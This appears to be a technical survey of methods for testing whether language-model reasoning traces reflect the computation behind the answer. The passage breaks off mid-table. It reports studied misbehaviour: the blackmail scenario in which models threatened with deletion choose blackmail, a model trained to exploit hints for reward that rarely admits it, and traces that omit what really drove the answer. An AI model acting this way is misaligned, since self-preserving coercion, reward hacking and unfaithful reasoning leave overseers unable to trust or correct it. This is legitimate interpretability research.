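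They sort the results into three modes by the necessity rate and how much accuracy the trace adds. In "genuine reasoning", the trace raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of its steps are necessary. In "scaffolding", the trace raises accuracy but few single steps are necessary. In "decoration", neither holds. They conclude that most leading models write decorative traces and that the exceptions are mainly models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

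### What a low necessity rate can mean

A low necessity rate has at least three possible explanations. The model may ignore the trace, the trace may contain the same information several times, or the question may be so easy that the model can recover whatever the experimenter removes. In the baker's trace, deleting S2 leaves the 84 in S3, deleting S3 leaves the 75 in S5, and deleting S6 leaves the 75 in both S3 and S5. So every sentence could have a necessity of zero even if the model would fail without the trace.

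Basu and Chakraborty's argument against redundancy reverses an inequality. They reason that if a trace contains k separate routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They conclude that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a short film review. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two would be enough, because if either route yields the answer alone, deleting a single step from one of them changes nothing.

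The comparison with accuracy is better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly more accurate at judging reviews without a trace, and only 11% of its sentences were necessary, so it is reasonable to call those traces decorative. But on math, a trace raised the same model's accuracy by 55 points, even though only 4% of single sentences were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty infer that in such cases the trace helps through its structure rather than its content. Redundancy explains the result just as well, since deleting one sentence may change nothing if other sentences repeat its content. Deleting every sentence that contains a particular number would help to separate the two explanations.

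They also wrote reviews with either one clear signal or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Conflicting signals raised the necessity rate from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for the open model GPT-OSS. The same model's reasoning can therefore look decorative on clear questions and much less so on ambiguous ones. An ambiguous review also leaves the model nearly undecided, so a small edit to the text may change its answer.

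The highest necessity rates are also suspect. The review task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would return its original answer about half the time. With one sentence and the full review, o4-mini returned its original answer 1.6% of the time. A capable model is unlikely to do that badly by misjudging reviews. A more likely cause is empty or unreadable replies, which the test counts as changed answers. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy of 0–3% on the same task without a trace suggests a similar problem, although Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning.

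They had already found one such error. Their program for extracting the news topic from each reply had been picking up topic words mentioned in passing. Correcting it raised Claude Opus's measured accuracy on that task from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity rate from 73% to 3.5%.

The role of reinforcement learning is uncertain as well. Basu and Chakraborty classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained with it, but they acknowledge that the developer hasn't disclosed the training. Their argument is partly circular because, as they also acknowledge, they judged by the model's behaviour.

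A low necessity rate also doesn't show that writing the steps was useless. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, distinguish whether writing a step was useful from whether the model still needs that step to reach the right answer. For example, the model might have needed S2 to write S3, but once S3 states 75, it can answer without S2.

Comparing different kinds of edits may not reveal what a step does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares four edits to single steps: deleting the step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its internal states with an average. The outcomes were highly correlated. Deletion and filler usually disturbed the later hidden states more than the other two edits, but no group of steps reacted in a distinctive way. The three questions used earlier to classify a whole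 trace may therefore have no clear answers for a single step.

### Letting the model write a different step

Altering and deleting a step both leave the rest of the trace fixed or cut it off. Resampling lets the model continue, so it can show how a sentence affects everything that follows. Bogdan and colleagues use it to calculate what they call counterfactual importance:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence Sᵢ, and have the model finish it 100 times. This gives a distribution of answers, p(A).
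2. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and have the model finish it 100 times. Each time it writes some sentence Tᵢ where Sᵢ was. This gives another set of answers, A′.
3. Keep only the continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ. A separate model that measures the similarity of sentences makes this decision.
4. Compare the two distributions:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

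D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

A step's importance is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that after S1, "We need the total minus the dropped rolls", the model answers 75 in 95% of continuations and 93 in the other 5%, because it adds the 9. When it begins with a different thought, it answers 75 in 60% and 93 in 40%. The importance of S1 is then 0.6 × log(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.05), or about 0.56 with natural logarithms.

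S2 could score close to zero in the same test, because once the model has written S1, it may eventually multiply 7 by 12 whatever it writes next. The answer depends on the product, but not on the model writing it at this point.

### Why the ranking of steps reverses

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten difficult math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all. For each sentence, they compared its counterfactual importance with the change in the model's forced answers from just before the sentence to just after it.

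Calculations had the largest effect of any sentence category under forced answers, but they ranked low under resampling, where sentences that state a plan or express doubt ranked highest. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Both rankings make sense because the measures capture different things. A forced answer depends on the information available so far, and a calculation often supplies the missing number. Resampling measures how a sentence changes what follows in the trace, and an earlier plan has often determined which calculation the model will do before it does it.

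One trace shows the difference. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count. Continuations from sentences 6 to 12 were less and less likely to be correct. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and from there it usually got 419,430 and then the correct answer, 19. Bogdan and Macar quote this sentence in full in a post about the work. An answer forced immediately after it was still wrong because the sentence contains no result, so a forced-answer test would not have shown its importance.

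The method takes a lot of computation. The average trace had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each would come to about 14,400 for a single trace. The method can also be unreliable where the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few continuations then contain a different sentence. Bogdan and colleagues give fewer than ten such continuations as an example of too few.

### Importance as a change in the chance of success

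Kullback–Leibler divergence has another weakness. It shows how much the answers changed but not in which direction, and it can be large merely because the model switched from one wrong answer to another. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use the advantage instead, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues freely from s, the trace so far. Q is the same probability after the model has written step a. Suppose the original answer is 75, and the model writes something like S1 half the time, reaching 75 in 95% of those cases and 60% of the others. Then V is 0.775, Q is 0.95, and the advantage of S1, Q − V, is 0.175.

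Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations per step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. In a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps in one set of math problems met this standard, and the share was even lower with reasoning on. The similarity between the 1.8% figure and the 2.3% from Zhao and colleagues is probably a coincidence, because the two studies use very different measures and thresholds. Traces for easy problems were less likely to contain any consequential step.

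Steps with similar wording can affect the final answer very differently. In two steps from one geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had made an error. The first, about the setup of the problem, left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, and specially trained ones still found few of them in correct solutions.

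With reasoning on, calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps most often consequential in correct traces. Calculations had ranked low for Bogdan and colleagues, so their rank may depend on the model, the problems or the measure.

A step can have an advantage of zero and still be needed to reach the answer. A capable model that evaluates a logical expression may succeed from every point in its trace, so no step raises its chance of success, but it still has to work out each part of the expression somewhere. The same applies to S2 if the model always multiplies 7 by 12 correctly.

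### Steps that come back

Resampling S2 once may not keep the 84 out of the trace, because the model could still write it two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample the sentence, look for the closest match to the original in the new text, and resample again from that point if the match is close enough. Resilience is the number of rounds before the content stops reappearing.

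They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never reappears:

importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The main test was a well-known scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive will delete it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

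Some of those traces contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader could easily take for the motive. These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than those in any other category. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The categories had differed little on the ordinary measure of importance.

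The result for survival sentences is strong evidence that these models didn't need to write them to choose blackmail. Macar and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle whether the network has an internal drive for self-preservation. The large effect for plans is less informative than it looks. Selecting traces that never contain a plan to blackmail almost guarantees a large effect, because such traces are unlikely to end in blackmail.

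### The objection to hand-written edits

Macar and colleagues also used the scenario to test the common assumption that a model reacts to an inserted sentence as it would to one of its own. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting a pause. These sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning itself.

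The inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail only slightly and inconsistently. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues think the inserted text is unusual enough that the model treats it as an error, and so ignores it or soon returns to its earlier reasoning.

The text right after the insertion partly supports this. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of its own. But it changed its plan at almost the same rate in both cases (64.7% and 67.4%), so the larger difference in outcomes must have come mostly from later in the trace or from how much the plans changed. The sentences may also have differed in content, since a hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is vague, while a doubt that the model develops from its own trace may refer to a specific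 problem with the plan.

The objection applies to the other tests too. A model given "84 − 9 = 73" after computing 84 may correct the mistake and answer 75. The experimenter would record no effect, even though the model had to process the step to correct it. Deleting a sentence can cause the opposite error, because the gap itself may disrupt the model's reasoning even if the model didn't need the missing content. Resampling avoids both problems, but it can test only sentences the model has some chance of writing.

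### Erasing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model instead of the text. They train it to forget the information in one step while trying to preserve its other abilities, then ask the question again. According to Zaman and Srivastava's formal description of the test, the model answers this time without writing a reasoning trace. If its answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and the whole trace counts as faithful if at least one step does.

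Applying the training to S2 would make the model unlikely to produce "7 × 12 = 84". If it could no longer answer 75 directly, its original answer probably depended on knowing that product. Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and could often change the answer by erasing a key step. The models also wrote traces afterwards that supported different answers, which suggests the training had changed more than the final choice. The steps that mattered most were often not the ones people found most plausible as explanations.

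This test measures whether the model relies on the knowledge a step expresses, not whether it reads the step. S2 could pass even if the model computes 75 before writing anything, in which case the sentence is decorative but describes something the model used. The test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes the questions where the trace changes the answer and its steps are most likely to be load-bearing.

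*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a related method that makes targeted changes to a model's parameters and measures how its confidence in the answer changes. A step gets high credit if the confidence changes a lot. This credit is meant to reflect the computation behind the step and not just its wording. Editing weights can also damage something else the answer depends on, so the experimenter has to check that unrelated answers stay the same.

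## Finding the point at which the answer is settled

A sentence can have no effect on the answer because it comes too late. Once a model has settled on 75, it may still write a doubt, a check and a conclusion without changing the answer. Several groups have tried to find the point after which the answer stays the same. The text beyond that point would seem to be decorative, and a developer could save computation by stopping the model there.

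### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues make the model answer before the first sentence of its trace and again after each sentence, and they record each answer and its probability. As an invented example, suppose a model that is poor at mental arithmetic writes the baker's trace and gives these results.

| Trace ends after | Most likely answer | Probability of 75 | Change | Stage |
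|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 73 (0.20) | 0.10 | | No-guess |
| S1 | 73 (0.60) | 0.25 | +0.15 | Mid-guess |
| S2 | 75 (0.93) | 0.93 | +0.68 | Final-guess |
| S3 | 75 (0.98) | 0.98 | +0.05 | Final-guess |
| S4 | 75 (0.97) | 0.97 | −0.01 | Final-guess |
| S5 | 75 (0.99) | 0.99 | +0.02 | Final-guess |
| S6 | 75 (0.99) | 0.99 | 0 | Final-guess |

If pᵢ is the probability after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

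i\* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

Here that is S2. The stages depend on a threshold halfway between the probability without a trace and the probability with the full trace:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

In this example, the threshold τ is about 0.55. In the no-guess stage, no answer is above τ. In a mid-guess, an answer is above τ but the model later abandons it, as with 73 after S1. In the final-guess stage, the answer above τ is the one the model ends up giving.

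The paper defines pᵢ inconsistently. The main text defines it as the probability of whichever answer is most likely at that point, while an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer. The choice matters in the baker's trace because, under the first definition, confidence rises by 0.40 at S1 and by 0.33 at S2. The boundary would therefore fall at S1, where 73 is still the model's most likely answer.

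The probability also covers only the first token of an answer. If a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, 73 and 75 start with the same token, so the method can't distinguish them. Scalena and colleagues discard traces where this happens, which removed about 9% of all traces but 57% of those that Google's Gemma 4 wrote for one math competition.

Other researchers define the settling point differently. Datta and colleagues use the last switch in the series of forced answers. Because answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, they also compute a smoothed series that accepts a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses the point at which the model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is correct. All three definitions give S2 in the table. They would give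 different results if S5 made the model favour 93 for a while before it returned to 75. The largest jump might still be at S2, but the last switch would come after S5.

### Where the largest jump falls

Scalena and colleagues tested three models on two sets of competition math problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. The sentence with the largest jump came 13–23% of the way through the trace in Gemma and 43–68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b.

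The text before the boundary often contained real changes of answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces with none. When the model attempted a problem several times, the same wrong answers tended to recur as mid-guesses, which suggests that the mid-guesses were not only noise from the forced answers.

Averaging across traces can make a sharp jump within each one look like gradual progress. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) forced small Qwen2.5 models to answer school math problems before their traces were complete. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the full trace. Accuracy could rise gradually like this if some traces jumped at the second step and others at the fifth. The results do show that these models seldom had the answer at the start, although the problems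 were fairly easy.

### Whether the later text has no effect

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction, much as Zhao and colleagues did for single steps, and forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers up to the boundary |
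|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier numbers clearly mattered more. But changing half of the later ones still changed the answer in 28% of runs, which would be unlikely if the later text had no effect. The model may have copied a corrupted conclusion, such as an S6 that now gave 77. In that case, the model didn't need the later text, but that text could still determine the answer.

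The two conditions also differed in how much of the trace was kept. Scalena and colleagues kept the whole trace when they corrupted the later text, so the model could still get the answer from the intact first part, but they removed everything after the boundary when they corrupted the earlier text. In the baker's trace, the first condition leaves a correct 84 in S2, while the second may leave no correct copy of any result. This probably explains some of the difference between the columns. A fairer comparison would corrupt the early numbers and keep the later sentences.

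The choice of traces also affects the results. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the probability by less than 0.5. Both rules would exclude the stronger model's trace from the first section, which raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.99 on the baker's problem. The first rule removes traces that may be decorative from beginning to end, so the study could underestimate how much text is unnecessary. The second removes traces that added little confidence, which makes a large jump more likely among those that remain. The reported positions therefore describe only traces that helped a great deal.

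The stability after the boundary is also partly due to how researchers find the boundary. They start from the model's final answer and look back for the point where it became settled. If S5 had corrected a mistake and changed the answer, the boundary would probably have been at S5, and S5 would not have counted as later text.

### Reading the answer from internal activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence requires an extra run for each one. Researchers can instead use a probe or the logit lens to estimate the answer from the hidden states that the network already computes.

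To build a probe, they collect hidden states from many traces, label each with the answer the model eventually gave, and train a small classifier to predict the label. Boppana and colleagues found that a simple probe that used the hidden state of one token did little better than chance. They had more success with an attention probe, which combines the hidden states h₁, …, h_t of all the tokens so far. In simplified form, it computes

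c = Σⱼ αⱼ V hⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(w · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(w · hₖ)

and predicts the answer from c. Training sets w, which determines how much weight each token gets, and V, which picks out the useful information. Scalena and colleagues use a similar probe to predict the stage (no-guess, mid-guess or final-guess) instead of the answer.

To find the point at which the answer is settled, researchers use the logit lens to look up its probability. This method, which also revealed intermediate results at filler dots, needs no training.

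Either method can detect an answer that the model is about to mention but has not settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the next candidate the model would name. They used an artificial puzzle with several candidates and took the hidden state just before the model named a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

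This doesn't invalidate answer probes in general. When Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's traces for MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. That setup is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used. Because the model, questions, positions and type of probe all changed at once, Han and colleagues can't tell which change reversed the result.

A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that could read whether a column had a carry from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model doing addition. Dalton then replaced the hidden states just before a column with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the complete answer that the new carry should give. A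 more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% of pairs at best. The model may still use the carry information, because the intervention may have missed the right place, but successful probing alone can't establish that it does.

### Performative reasoning on easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with attention probes, forced answers and a text monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and either named the answer reached so far or replied that there wasn't one yet.

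On MMLU, probes and forced answers often predicted the final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference between the probe's rate and the monitor's.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
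| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the two accuracies rose at the same rate, even if the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout. The contrast is much weaker in gpt-oss-120b than in DeepSeek-R1, which produced the most striking figures.

The monitor's instructions let it answer only once the text points to an answer, so it would lag behind the probe on any trace that gives its conclusion only at the end. The gap therefore shows that the text doesn't yet reveal what the model will say. The model might still be using that text to check its answer.

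Two MMLU questions show the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave one answer a probability above 90% from the first step. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe changed to another answer.

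Boppana and colleagues also counted what they call inflection points, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end. These traces had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. They write in the summary that inflection points appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but a roughly twofold difference in rate is much weaker than that. In some settings the model reconsidered after the probe had changed, and in others before.

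Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" appeared about as often after the commitment boundary as before it on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA-Diamond. So readers can't tell from a "Wait" like the one in S4 whether the answer is still open, though the word may be slightly more common when a model is unsure.

### Five kinds of mismatch

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues check at each step whether the logit lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine open models and seven benchmarks, with steps where both were "no" counted as agreement.

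They then sorted the disagreements into five types. Because the types overlap, the shares are of 168,302 detections, not of steps.

| Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | Lens and text disagree, and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The lens probability changes sharply while the text states no new answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | Lens and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
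| Silent error correction | Several steps of disagreement end without a correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues describe the 58.0% as text written after the model had committed to its answer. But a step can meet the criterion without that commitment if the answer is already in the text and the lens probability is low and flat. Gemma 3 27B's design, for example, compresses probabilities so much that all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated, though leaving it out lowers the overall share only to 56.5%.

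Other evidence is mixed on whether confabulated steps come after the model has committed to an answer. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the lens gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85, so most of those probably did. But about 85% of all confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, meaning the method found no stretch of two or more steps in which the answer was settled but unwritten. The 58.0% figure is therefore better read as the share of mismatches where the lens reading barely moved.

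Li and colleagues used a donor-corruption test to check whether the model used these steps. They replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace and kept the rest of the trace unchanged. In 1,733 traces where no other type was present, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step lowered it by 2.1. The confabulated steps seem to matter less than others, but replacing almost any single step did little harm. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so at least some of those steps affected the answers.

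Li and colleagues also cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer, which was correct 7.8 points more often than after a cut at a random step. Part of this advantage comes from cutting where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, because a forced answer there is more likely to be right whether or not the later text matters. The advantage shrank to 2.8 points overall when the comparison was a cut one or two steps away, and it disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. They conclude that on such tasks the model may still be computing the answer at these steps.

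The lens is unreliable on math. In one problem, a Qwen model derived a lower bound of 16, but the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00. In the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rose to 1.00. By the paper's definitions, this jump counts as hidden reasoning, although the model had written out the reasoning one step earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect the answer token instead of knowledge of the solution. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with probes.

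The method also can't detect that a model has committed early to a wrong answer, because the lens tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model ends up giving.

### Stopping the model early

If text after the boundary is unnecessary, stopping there should save tokens without reducing accuracy. Three studies tested this by using probes to decide when to stop.

| Study | Model and questions | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
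|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | Keeps 97% of it |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | Keeps 97% of it |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, math | 41% | Loses 2.6 points |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 39% | Keeps 89% of it |
| Scalena and colleagues, stopping later | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 26% | Keeps 98% of it |
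| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic | 6% | Falls from 97% to 86% |

Scalena and colleagues claim token savings of up to 55% "with negligible impact on model performance", but the paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 35%. Gemma reached 55% on MATH-500, but there the probe missed the boundary in 25% of traces and stopped too soon in 16%. On the logic puzzles, the model lost 11 points of accuracy while saving only 6% of its tokens.

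These losses show that nobody can yet reliably recognise the true boundary while the model is still writing, because a confident guess partway through can look like a final answer until the model abandons it. The probe sometimes stops before the boundary, so the losses aren't evidence that the text after it matters.

### Difficulty, model family or benchmark

The three main studies explain the variation differently. Boppana and colleagues attribute it mainly to difficulty, Scalena and colleagues to the model family, and Li and colleagues to the benchmark.

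The first two studies may disagree because they included different traces. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty made a large difference because the models could already answer many MMLU questions correctly before writing anything. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly at the start. Without those traces, difficulty can have less effect, and differences in how models write are easier to see.

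The evidence that agreement depends more on the benchmark than on the model is weaker than it first appears. Li and colleagues compared the average agreement of four models and found no reliable difference, while the averages for different benchmarks varied widely. But averaging over seven benchmarks hides large differences between models on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 19% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 90% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A single benchmark can also distort the overall pattern. Traces seemed to help accuracy most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42), but the correlation was +0.09 without ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

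Some of the best evidence for difficulty comes from experiments that keep the model the same. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, forced answers at regular points in the traces of three DeepSeek models. They wanted to count right answers that the text had not already given away. If a(r) is accuracy after a fraction r of the trace, and g(r) is the share of those right answers already written in it, their score is

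LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on school math problems in English, 0.30 on the same problems in Swahili, and 0.06 on AIME problems. The mathematics was identical in English and Swahili, so the question's difficulty for the model, rather than the benchmark's content, delayed the answer.

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The average alone doesn't show how often the answer changed. The table gives the share of traces whose answer never changed, after smoothing.

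| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% |
| Writing a search query | 63% |
| Math problems with a numeric answer | 24% |

On math problems, the answer changed at least once in about three-quarters of traces. Tool-choice tasks, which hardly need a trace, lower the average considerably.

A model can settle on its answer early even when a question is hard. Datta and colleagues measured how much of the trace came after the last enduring change of answer on three more difficult sets. The share was 33% on AIME 2026, where the model got 73% of questions right, 60% on GPQA-Diamond (56% right), and 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (5% right). A model that can't solve a problem may settle on a guess early and then write a long defence of it. These results suggest that answers form latest on problems that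 a model can solve only by working through them, and earlier on those that are very easy or out of reach. Three sets with different formats can't establish this pattern, but it fits the other results better than the rule that harder questions produce less performative text.

### When a check passes

Even if a model has reached 75 by S3 and its answer doesn't change afterwards, S5 isn't necessarily decorative. A check can be useful even if it finds no error. But a check that confirms the answer leaves its probability unchanged, and so does a sentence that does nothing. Forced answers, probes and the logit lens can't tell the two apart because they all measure change.

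Some arithmetic shows how large the problem is. Let e be the probability that the first answer is wrong, c the chance that checking corrects a wrong answer, and f the chance that it spoils a right one. The gain in accuracy from checking is

gain = e·c − (1 − e)·f

With invented values of e = 0.05, c = 0.6 and f = 0.01, checking changes the answer in about 4% of traces and raises accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the other 96%, the check looks decorative, although the model did the same kind of checking in every trace and could not predict which checks would find an error.

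*First Try Matters* (2025) found that the text reasoning models write after their first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points, depending on the question set. In most cases, fewer than 2% of the later passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. A low rate can be expected when the first answer is usually right, because few passages then have anything to correct. It would be more informative to know how often a model fixes its answer when the first one is wrong. The results support shorter checking on easy questions, because the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

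Li and colleagues answer this objection by noting that in 314 traces, the answer never changed during a confabulated step. If the model were really checking, they argue, it should sometimes have changed its answer. But they define a confabulated step as one where the probability changes by less than 0.02, so a check that found an error would usually not have counted as one. The donor-corruption test is a better response because it shows that the model hardly used the words of those steps. But it tests only the traces as the model wrote them, so it can't show what a check would have done after a mistake either.

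*Drop the Act* (2026) builds the same asymmetry into training. It places commitment at the first point where the model would answer correctly if forced to answer, and treats later text as performative. In one school math problem, the model first answered 1,200, then subtracted a dragon's reach and corrected itself to 200. The correction counts as real reasoning because it comes before commitment, and only the later restatement is performative. Under this rule, the same check would be real reasoning if it found an error and performative if it didn't. Training against performative checks could therefore also discourage checks that find errors.

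Testing whether S5 is a working check requires seeing what happens when S3 is wrong. The sufficiency half of the True Thinking Score does something similar by damaging the earlier steps. A test closer to normal use would collect traces in which the model itself wrote a wrong result at S3, then compare the answer it gives when forced to answer at that point with the answer it gives after continuing freely. If the model often corrects 73 to 75, its checking works, even though in most traces the check doesn't change the probability of the answer.

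## Testing whether the words describe the computation

If a model regularly corrects a wrong S3 in S5, its check works, but the trace may still misrepresent what the network did. It may state something that never happened, as when a model writes "I add 12 seven times" but actually recalls that seven twelves are 84. It may also omit a cause of the answer, such as an answer key in the prompt. Barez and colleagues treat omission as a failure of completeness, one of their four requirements for a faithful explanation.

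Experimenters can test for omissions by putting a cause into the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. They can't plant a computation this way, so testing for misdescription requires a way to find out what happened inside the network.

### The hint test

The usual test for omissions has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
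3. Keep only the cases where the model changed its answer to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is the share of cases kept in step 3 in which the trace mentions the hint. The hint points to a wrong answer because a model that gives the right answer may have worked it out without the hint. Suppose a model answers 75 to the baker's problem, but answers 57 when the prompt contains the note "answer key: 57". Its trace reaches 57 through a faulty subtraction and doesn't mention the note. The test records an omission. It doesn't measure whether the faulty subtraction also misdescribes how the model got 57.

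Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biases to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the worked examples' answers. The models' answers shifted, but their traces didn't mention the biases.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The traces of a model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

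### How much depends on the judge

Young repeated the test with 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using more explicit versions of the six hints. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and these changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 runs. Young used two methods to determine whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In one, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three language models voted on the traces where it found none. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer.

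| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, phrase search and vote | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
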